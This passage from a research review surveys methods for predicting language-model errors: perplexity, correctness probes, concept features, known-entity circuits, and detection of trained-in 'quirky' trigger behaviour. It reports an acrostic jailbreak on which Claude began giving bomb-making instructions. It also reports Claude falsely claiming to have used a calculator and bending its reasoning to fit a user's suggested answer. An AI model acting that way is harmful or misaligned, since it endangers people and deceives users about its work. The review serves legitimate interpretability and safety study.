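*AP-OOD* (2026) suggests how strong the missing comparison might be. It tested detectors of unfamiliar text on a small language model, using five kinds of material, including tweets and clinical notes. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 77.6, and the Mahalanobis distance had 67.8. A new method that learns from the model's internal representations reached 86.7, so internal information can improve on perplexity at recognising unfamiliar text. The task did not involve predicting errors.

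In the same tests, perplexity had an AUROC of 99.2 for tweets but 48.3, slightly worse than guessing, for a collection of reports. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) argued that perplexity was unsuitable for models that summarise or translate, because the scores of familiar and unfamiliar documents overlapped heavily. However, that paper measured the perplexity of the model's output, while Haller and colleagues measured the perplexity of the input.

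Haller and colleagues measure the probes' decline against perplexity and do not treat perplexity as a competing detector. Their main result could even support using it as one, because the probes tend to get worse as perplexity rises. In the most important exception, translating the True-False statements lowered the neural-network probe's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B without a measurable rise in perplexity, so a monitor based on perplexity would not have detected the drop.

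Perplexity also poorly predicts which subjects are fragile. High-school US history had one of the lowest perplexities among the MMLU topics but one of the steepest declines, with a slope of −1.80. Electrical engineering had three times the perplexity and a slope of −0.20. The long passages in the history questions may partly explain the difference. The engineering probe also started from an AUROC of 0.64, so it had less room to fall.

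These exceptions suggest that activations contain information about reliability that perplexity does not capture. However, they concern whole datasets and topics, and a monitor has to judge single answers. To test this directly, one could record the perplexity of each altered question, its energy or probe score, and whether the model answered correctly, then check whether the energy or probe score predicts errors among questions with similar perplexity.

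Zhu and colleagues identified many corrupted words from an even simpler signal, the way the words split into tokens. Their F1 score was 0.70 to 0.75 (F1 combines the share of corrupted words found with the share of flags that are right). But corrupted numbers, which did the most damage in their maths problems, usually couldn't be detected this way.

Altering the text can also be part of the detector. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a classifier for wrong answers that uses a model's activations and how much they shift when a keyword in the prompt changes. Adding the shifts to the activations raised AUROC on questions about scientists by 0.016 for a Llama model, 0.018 for a Mistral model and 0.091 for a Qwen model. The benefit was clearest when the classifier was applied without retraining to questions from other fields, where the activations alone lost much more of their predictive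 value.

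## Probes trained to predict wrong answers

The last of the five warning signals described earlier was a separate probe trained to predict errors. This correctness probe needs no list of concepts, but a low score does not show what went wrong.

### Training the probe and setting a threshold

To build a correctness probe for a language model, researchers

1. give the model several thousand questions with known answers and collect its responses, often several per question;
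2. mark each response 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not;
3. record the model's activations at a chosen token before, during or after the response;
4. fit a probe that predicts the marks from the activations, trying many layers and keeping the one that works best on questions they have set aside;
5. choose a threshold below which the system abstains, meaning that it withholds the answer or passes the question to a person or a stronger model.

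The choice of token matters a great deal. If a probe reads the activations before the response, it can save the compute of generating a bad one, but it gives every response to the same question the same score. Reading the activations after the response could let the probe distinguish good responses from bad ones.

For step 5, suppose a probe scores ten set-aside responses. The six right ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the four wrong ones get 0.80, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.

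| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that are right | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 83% | 1 |
| 0.82 | 3 | 100% | 3 |

The best threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −c and abstaining is worth 0, then answering is better than abstaining when p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c), where p is the probability of being right. The threshold is 0.5 if the penalty for a mistake equals the gain from a right answer, and 0.8 if it is four times as large. These thresholds only work if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 are right. A high AUROC does not guarantee calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank the responses.

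### Before the model answers

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In their main test on maths problems, a model answered each question five times, and the probe had to predict whether its most common answer was right. They compared the probes with two simple predictors that saw only the text of the question. One used its word count and the other used its words, giving more weight to rare ones. The AUROCs for four of the settings were:

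| Model | Answers right | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Question's words | Question's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The activations usually contain information about success that the wording of the question does not. But when the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a single answer to each maths problem, question length predicted its success better than the linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68). On programming problems, the question's words predicted one reasoning model's success slightly better than the probe did.

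The linear probe got worse as GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information the probe needs is still there but no longer lies along a single direction, because a small neural network recovered much of the lost performance. I put more weight on a simpler explanation.

Performance fell about as much for the two predictors that saw only the question's text as it did for the linear probe, so the remaining errors seem harder to predict from the question by any method. That makes sense, because the more a model works out after reading the question, the less its success is already determined when it finishes reading.

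The evidence for the neural network's recovery is also weak. The maths figures are averages over three benchmarks, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. GPT-OSS-20B got 28 of them right at the high setting, so the AUROC for that benchmark depends on where the probe ranks the two it got wrong. On a separate set of 2,975 competition problems, where the probes predicted how often the model would succeed, the neural network did far worse than the linear probe at the high setting, with a rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

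Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models or reasoning settings. They sent each question to the model or setting with the highest p − λc, where p is the probe's predicted chance of success, c is the typical cost and λ is the weight given to cost. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

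### While the model is answering

A model may start a problem well and then make a mistake halfway through. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, therefore apply a probe at every token of the solution. The probe estimates

V_t = P(final answer is right | question and first t tokens).

In training, every token is labeled by whether the final answer is correct, so a 300-token solution that ends in a wrong answer supplies 300 examples labeled 0. In use, the system abandons a solution as soon as the probe's estimate that the final answer will be correct falls below a threshold. For example, the estimate might drop from 0.7 to 0.2 when the model treats a weekly wage as a daily one. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would stop there.

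Davidov and colleagues prove that, with a perfect estimate of V_t and a fixed value for abstaining, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because it stops only when finishing has a lower expected value than abstaining. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a set point, because a solution that looks hopeless sometimes recovers.

They tested the method on two small models and two maths benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 normally gets 16% right. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. However, abstaining this often also withholds many correct answers. Phi-3 would normally solve 160 out of 1,000 problems. With 90% abstention, it answers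 100 and gets 64 right, which is 96 fewer correct answers.

The method did much better than the alternatives, which included the same kind of probe applied only before the solution or at one fixed token. This suggests that much of the useful information appears while the model is working. But some of the advantage could come from length. Davidov and colleagues note that wrong solutions tend to be longer, and a longer solution gives the estimate more chances to dip below the threshold. A rule that stops solutions based only on their length would be a useful comparison.

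The probe also transferred well between benchmarks. After training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it did almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on that benchmark. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker, but the probe beat all the alternatives in both directions. It had evidently learned more than the wording of one benchmark, although in both cases the same model was doing step-by-step maths.

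### Shortcuts in the finished answer

A probe that reads a finished answer has more information, but it can also rely on more shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, the probe can score well by measuring length but may fail on a dataset where length and correctness are unrelated.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts by changing the labels. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate:

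| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

The four cases were equally common in training, so neither the answer's length nor the appended word could predict the label on its own. Bhandari and colleagues trained neural-network probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them without retraining on HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about many obscure people and things. They compared these probes with ordinary ones that read the last token of the answer and predicted directly whether it was right. Each cell gives the AUROC of the four-case probe, followed by that of the ordinary one:

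| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The ordinary probes did better on familiar data for two of the three models, but the four-case probes did better in five of the six transfer tests. One would expect this if the ordinary probes had learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA.

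The new labels do not fully rule out those shortcuts, though. Suppose 80% of short answers are right and 80% of long answers are wrong. A probe that predicts 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long answer followed by "False", and 0 otherwise, will be correct 80% of the time using only length and the appended word. A neural network probe can easily learn this combination, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe can't learn it unless the model has already combined the two cues, so this shortcut is less likely to explain the linear results. But those results are weaker, with AUROCs on TriviaQA between 0.61 and 0.71 for the best linear method.

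The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. When Bhandari and colleagues removed the appended word, the four-case neural-network probe still worked on Gemma (0.70) but was not significantly better than chance on Llama or Qwen.

Another of their experiments shows why tests on familiar data can mislead. They compressed Gemma's activations to 16 dimensions and retrained the probe. The retrained probe kept 72% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but had no significant advantage on PopQA.

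### Features linked to kinds of error

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used SAE features to get closer to the cause of an error. Their subject was hallucination, where a model produces a fluent but false answer, and they worked with Gemma 2 9B. They first looked for layers where the SAE features of hallucinated answers moved sharply away from the average for factual answers, and found them at layers 23 to 35. Then they estimated how much each feature favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

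C_i = s_i d_i · (u_wrong − u_right).

Here s_i is the feature's value, d_i is its decoder direction, and the two u's are the model's output weights for the first tokens of the competing answers.

Suppose a feature has a value of 3, and each unit raises the score of "Edison" by 0.4 and the score of "Tesla" by 0.1. The feature then contributes 3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.9 towards "Edison", the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest contributions and trained one logistic-regression probe on them.

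They trained on HaluEval and also tested on TriviaQA. AUROC is given here as a percentage:

| Method | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| HaloScope (uses ordinary activations) | 84.4 | 78.9 |
| SAPLMA (probe on ordinary activations) | 79.1 | 64.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| Entropy of the output, adjusted for length | 54.9 | 70.9 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among repeated answers after grouping those with the same meaning. HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope shrinks from 8.5 points to 1.5 on the unfamiliar dataset. SAPLMA was far ahead of both uncertainty measures on HaluEval but falls below them on the unfamiliar dataset. The HaluEval test set has only 360 examples, and Chen and colleagues report HalluSAE's accuracy on it as 82.8% in one place and 85.6% in another, so small differences deserve little weight.

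Four features seemed to correspond to particular errors. One was active when the model gave 1993 as the year, and another when it shifted a number, for instance by four years. A third was active when it confused people in the same field, such as Tesla and Edison, and the fourth when it swapped celebrities, such as Tolkien and Rowling. For each feature, at least nine of the ten examples that activated it most were hallucinations.

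That purity is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose the four features from the top 50 partly because they were the most active on hallucinations. They also did not test whether the features could identify the type of error in new answers, and their detector combines all 100 features into a single score. FailSAE, the image method described earlier, does predict the type of failure, but its categories concern damage to the image rather than concepts.

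### Comparison with confidence and repeated answers

Researchers have to compare a probe with the model's confidence in its output and the agreement among its repeated answers, neither of which requires access to activations. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) makes this comparison for models that answer questions about text in images and videos. Such a model might misread a speed limit of 50 as 60, and it should abstain if it cannot read the sign.

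They averaged the activations over the tokens of the answer and trained a small neural network at each layer. The five best layers then voted on whether to abstain. The table gives the share of correct decisions, averaged over four benchmarks, where a decision is correct if the system gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five probes | 75.0% | 72.7% |
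| Agreement among five answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Model's stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |

The probes did best on both models, but for Gemma their lead over agreement was small. A useless rule can also score fairly well on this measure. On the video benchmark, Qwen would have scored about 63% by never answering, compared with 73.8% with the probes.

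The comparison changes when the probes face a benchmark they were not trained on. Here each method used one benchmark for training or for choosing its threshold, and the table gives its average on the other three:

| First benchmark | Qwen, probes | Qwen, agreement | Gemma, probes | Gemma, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | 66.8% | 63.1% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 53.7% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 68.5% |
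| HierText | 63.1% | 64.8% | 58.6% | 68.5% |
| EgoTextVQA | 62.3% | 64.2% | 57.7% | 74.0% |

Agreement outperformed the probes in seven of the eight cases. The exception was a probe trained on OCRBench v2, the most varied benchmark, so broader training data may help. A probe on attention patterns, which record how much the model draws on each part of the image, transferred somewhat better than the probes on activations. When trained on OCRBench v2, the attention probe slightly outperformed agreement, averaged over the two models.

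Checking whether answers agree required five answers per question here, while the probes needed one. It also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. A probe might catch such a mistake, but these averages do not show how often it does. Testing the probes only on questions where all five answers agree could show this.

### Hard questions and general doubt

The main objection to correctness probes is that they may detect difficult questions rather than mistakes, and still score well. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and is right twice. A probe that assigns 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.2 to every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.85, although it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

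Lugoloobi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on difficulty. They used about 4,000 problems from a school maths competition, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes predicted those ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this gap may be noise, since five attempts per question give only a rough estimate of GPT-OSS-20B's success rate.

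The probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's success nevertheless predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did. The correlation between the probes' predictions and the ratings fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned for longer. So these probes detect more than difficulty for people. They could still be detecting only difficulty for the model, and a probe that reads activations before the answer cannot detect more than that.

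Probes that read the answer could detect more than the difficulty of the question. Difficulty alone is hard to reconcile with the large gains Davidov and colleagues found from reading partial solutions. Bhandari and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong answer per question in their test sets. This reduces the influence of difficulty but does not remove it, because some questions have only right or only wrong answers. A stricter test would measure how well a probe ranks right answers above wrong answers to the same question, since both would then have the same difficulty.

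The probes may also respond to any sign of doubt. Yao and colleagues tested probes trained on HierText on images with hidden or noisy text, on questions about text that did not exist, and on answers that they had opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The probes on activations made better decisions on the altered data than on the original data in seven of eight combinations of model and alteration. Yao and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned a general representation of uncertainty. Such a representation is useful for abstention, but it supports the objection that the probe's score does not identify any particular concept.

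A model asked how many watermelon slices are on a red plate might answer incorrectly because it misidentified papaya as watermelon, miscounted, or used the wrong plate. A correctness probe could give the answer a score of 0.2 in all three cases. The system can abstain based on that score alone, but anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know which error occurred.

### Checking one concept at a time

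One way to identify the concept is to ask about it separately. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tested something close to this in mathematics, where definitions determine whether an object falls under a concept. A group is, roughly, a set of things that can be combined and whose combinations can be undone. In an abelian group, the order of combination makes no difference. The integers under addition are abelian because 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. The group S₃, which contains the six ways of rearranging three objects, is not abelian, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

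Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", covering 18 objects and concepts such as "abelian group", "field" and "tree". A linear probe used the activations at the end of each statement to predict whether it was true. To test the probe on "abelian group", Gangloff trained it only on statements about other concepts. The test used true statements and near misses, where the object belongs to a broader concept but not to the one being tested. For example, S₃ is a group but not an abelian group.

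| What the probe received | What Gangloff held out | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of a 7-billion-parameter model | One concept | about 0.85 |
| Activations of a 32-billion-parameter model | One concept | about 0.98 |
| Word counts | One concept | 0.20 |
| Activations averaged so that only the object remained | Control test | 0.41–0.43 |

The two activation probes did about as well when Gangloff held out an object instead of a concept. The word-count probe's score rose to 0.58, which is not far above chance. The models therefore seem to represent "this object is an instance of this concept" in much the same way across mathematical concepts.

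The last row shows a check for whether the probe relies on the object alone, not a test of transfer to new concepts. Some objects are instances of many concepts, so a probe might do well by recognising the object and ignoring the concept. To rule this out, Gangloff averaged the activations over all statements about the same object with the same wording, which removed the information about the concept. The probe then did worse than chance, so information about the object alone cannot explain the main result. Among statements about the same object, the original probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on both models.

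A monitor could break an answer into short claims, such as "this fruit is a watermelon" and "this plate is red", and score each one with the probe. The probe would not need examples of every concept, and the lowest-scoring claim would be the place to look for a mistake. But Gangloff's labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model made a mistake. If the model mistakes a papaya for a watermelon, the probe may well rate that claim as true.

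Ordinary concept scores did much worse at this task. Gangloff built a vector for each concept by averaging the activations on texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts. The resulting scores measured what a text was about rather than whether the concept applied. Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers (ℤ) did, probably because S₃ is a standard example of a group that is not abelian. The vectors also gave "ℤ is a field" and "ℤ is not a field" nearly the same score.

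The same limitation appeared when the models solved problems. Across 360 written solutions, the vectors detected which techniques a model was using, such as proof by induction, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80. But after Gangloff controlled for difficulty and length, a stronger score for a technique did not predict a correct answer in either model.

Building the vector differently helped. Gangloff took activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and subtracted the average for objects outside the concept from the average for objects inside it. The new vectors separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 on questions about objects left out of the averages. On longer texts about the objects, however, they got at most two of six closely matched pairs (such as the integers and S₃ for "abelian group") right.

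## Case studies of misapplied concepts and planted failures

Researchers test more directly which concept caused an error by changing one internal signal and checking whether the answer changes. They have done this most thoroughly for the concept "known entity", which affects whether a language model answers a question or replies that it doesn't know. Other researchers plant a failure by training a model to behave differently in certain contexts, so they know when a detector should give a warning.

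### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they looked for SAE features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature's separation score was the difference between these two rates, so a feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would not qualify.

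The two features distinguished between very similar names. One was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and the other on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, which is called steering. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline to answer nearly every time. Steering with the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often. In one example, steering with the known-entity feature led the model to make up details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

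The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads that fetch facts about an entity attend less to unfamiliar names, and steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to familiar names as well.

However, these features classify names, and a model can give a wrong answer about a name it knows. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for features whose activity just before the model answered differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in an earlier Gemma model predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

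### How Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for part of the model, then used it to draw graphs of how features influence each other on a given prompt. Because the graphs describe the substitute, they tested their conclusions by changing features in the original model. Their account has four steps:

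1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, it also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. Once the "can't answer" features are weak enough, other features determine what the answer will be.

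Outside the chat format, Claude completed the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. It answered the same question about Michael Jordan correctly.

Claude also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. But when asked for a paper by the better-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, although more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues then tried changing the features:

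| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes expresses uncertainty |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Not enough to make it decline |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

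The misfire in the Karpathy case has a traceable cause. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as the "known answer" circuit misfiring because the model recognises a name. But the features may be correctly registering that Karpathy is familiar, and the mistake may be that familiarity suppresses the model's default of declining to answer. If so, a monitor that checks only whether the name is familiar would miss the error.

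The activation was weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, which might have been a warning. However, a single example can't show how often weak activation precedes a made-up answer, or how often it precedes a correct one.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. They had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. They got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are selected successes. That quarter measures how often the researchers could understand some of the computation, whether or not the model had made a mistake, so it is not a detection rate. Anthropic also says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts of tens of words.

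### A miss and an unsupported answer

In the same study, Claude began to answer a harmful request, apparently because it had failed to connect a hidden word with the request for instructions. A user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked how to make one. Claude pieced the word together letter by letter and began to give instructions before it stopped. When it had written the word, two features that might be related to harmful requests or refusals were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached on a direct request. Lindsey and colleagues then activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the original answer. This activated "harmful request" features and could make Claude refuse immediately.

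They also found an answer that seemed unsupported. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. This is weak evidence because the transcoder could have missed one. In a further test that did not depend on the transcoder, the user suggested an answer and Claude worked backwards to reasoning that supported it. Changing the suggestion consistently changed the reasoning's conclusion. Similar suggestions did not stop Claude from correctly working out the square root of 64.

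### Wrong answers about familiar subjects

Karpathy's case seems to belong to a larger class of errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a real association between Obama and Chicago, which would produce a correct answer if the question were where he studied.

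They collected 12,293 answers to factual questions from Llama 3 8B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. They then tried to separate each kind from correct answers, with these AUROCs:

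| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Wikipedia page views detect the other errors almost as well as the probes do, which suggests that the probes mostly detect whether the subject is familiar. On associated errors, page views and the answer's probability do no better than guessing. The probes do a little better, so the activations seem to contain some further information about these errors.

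Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject about as much as correct answers do, so it is unsurprising that attention to the subject can't separate the two. The low scores for the other probes are more informative.

Associated errors are a minority of the errors here, but their share is larger for popular subjects. They made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and nearly 30% on the most popular, where 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so a detector tested mainly on obscure subjects could seem better than it would be in ordinary use.

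The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline to answer questions. After training on the other errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

### Whether the model uses the features

Steering can change a model's behaviour by pushing a feature far beyond its normal values. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the activations. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the same features matter at ordinary values.

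They paired a question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity, and copied the feature's value from the second into the first. They then measured

ρ = (change in how often the model declines) / (normal difference between the two kinds of question).

Suppose a model declines to answer 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If copying the feature raises the first rate to 15%, an increase of 5 points, ρ is 5/50, or 0.1. A ρ of 1 would mean that the feature alone reproduces the whole gap.

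Che and Li confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering works. But copying the features' natural values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. A separate direction for refusing instructions had an effect at natural values, so the test can detect such effects.

This weakens the claim that the unknown-entity feature normally makes the model decline. The model may still use familiarity in another form. Che and Li also tested directions based on the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Llama, adding the natural "unknown" value had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. Removal worked better in Gemma. They also cite Vicentino's replication on a Qwen model, where steering single features did not improve calibration.

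A feature does not have to cause a behaviour to be a useful warning. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma 2 model about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and matched real ones. A linear probe separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000), and one SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. But making that feature up to 50 times stronger did not make the model decline to answer more often.

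Without any intervention, the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities, so it often failed to use a signal that a monitor could have used. Many of the invented names were obviously strange, which made detection easier, although an attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Neither test covers the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect, where the subject is familiar and only the answer is wrong.

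### Signals to decline that are too weak

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined what happens to such signals in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary information. Just before each response, they computed

Δ = (highest score of any token that would begin an answer) − (highest score of any token that would begin an "I don't know").

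A positive Δ means the model is leaning towards an answer. Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The sign of Δ matched the full response about 98% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for the components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head and each block of neurons. They trained the gates to increase Δ on answerable questions and reduce it on unanswerable ones. A median of 5.2% of components mattered. Those that promoted answering were generally in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining to answer came later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

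This differs from the account of Claude, where declining is the default and familiarity has to suppress it. Both accounts could be right, because the models, questions and methods differ. The labels for the components are also rather too simple. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components labelled as promoting answering, 31.7% of responses switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way.

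Unlike most of these case studies, this one measured detection on a large set of questions. A small neural network that used the circuit's components as input recognised answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.782 for Δ alone. The same kind of network reached about 0.76 with an equal number of random components from outside the circuit, so finding the right components helped. HaMI, an existing detector that uses the full activations, reached about 0.84. The labels cover only whether a question is answerable, so these results don't show whether the circuit can help detect wrong answers to ordinary questions.

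### Detecting a planted failure

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the typicality check described earlier to a model's behaviour in general, so researchers need trusted examples but do not have to know what might go wrong. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this with researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

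One study trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a name such as Bob. Detectors trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among harder questions with new names. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. With 16 names of each kind, detection became harder on many tasks.

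Johnston and colleagues compared several measurements of the model's activity and several ways to score them. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which flags a point if its surroundings are much emptier than those of its nearest neighbours. For SAE features, the simplest score was the number of active features that had never been active on the trusted examples. They also estimated how much each attention head affected the choice between "yes" and "no". The table gives average AUROCs across tasks:

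| What the detector measures | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of attention heads on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| SAE features | Number of new features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | Probe score | 0.642 | not reported |
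| Answers to rephrased questions | Size of the change | 0.506 | not reported |

SAE features did no better than ordinary activations. The number of new features correlated at 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers, so the two measures succeeded and failed in the same cases. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test examples did better, with the best reaching 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

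The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on the science and hemisphere tasks, so there was little to detect. In the science task, over 99% of the answers were also "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set, which made normal prompts look unusual too. But the detectors did little better than guessing even on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned the planted behaviour.

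A detector that succeeds in this test may not be detecting errors, because Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. Johnston and colleagues report those cases separately. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 when they would not. The detector therefore responds to the Bob context whether or not that context leads to a mistake.

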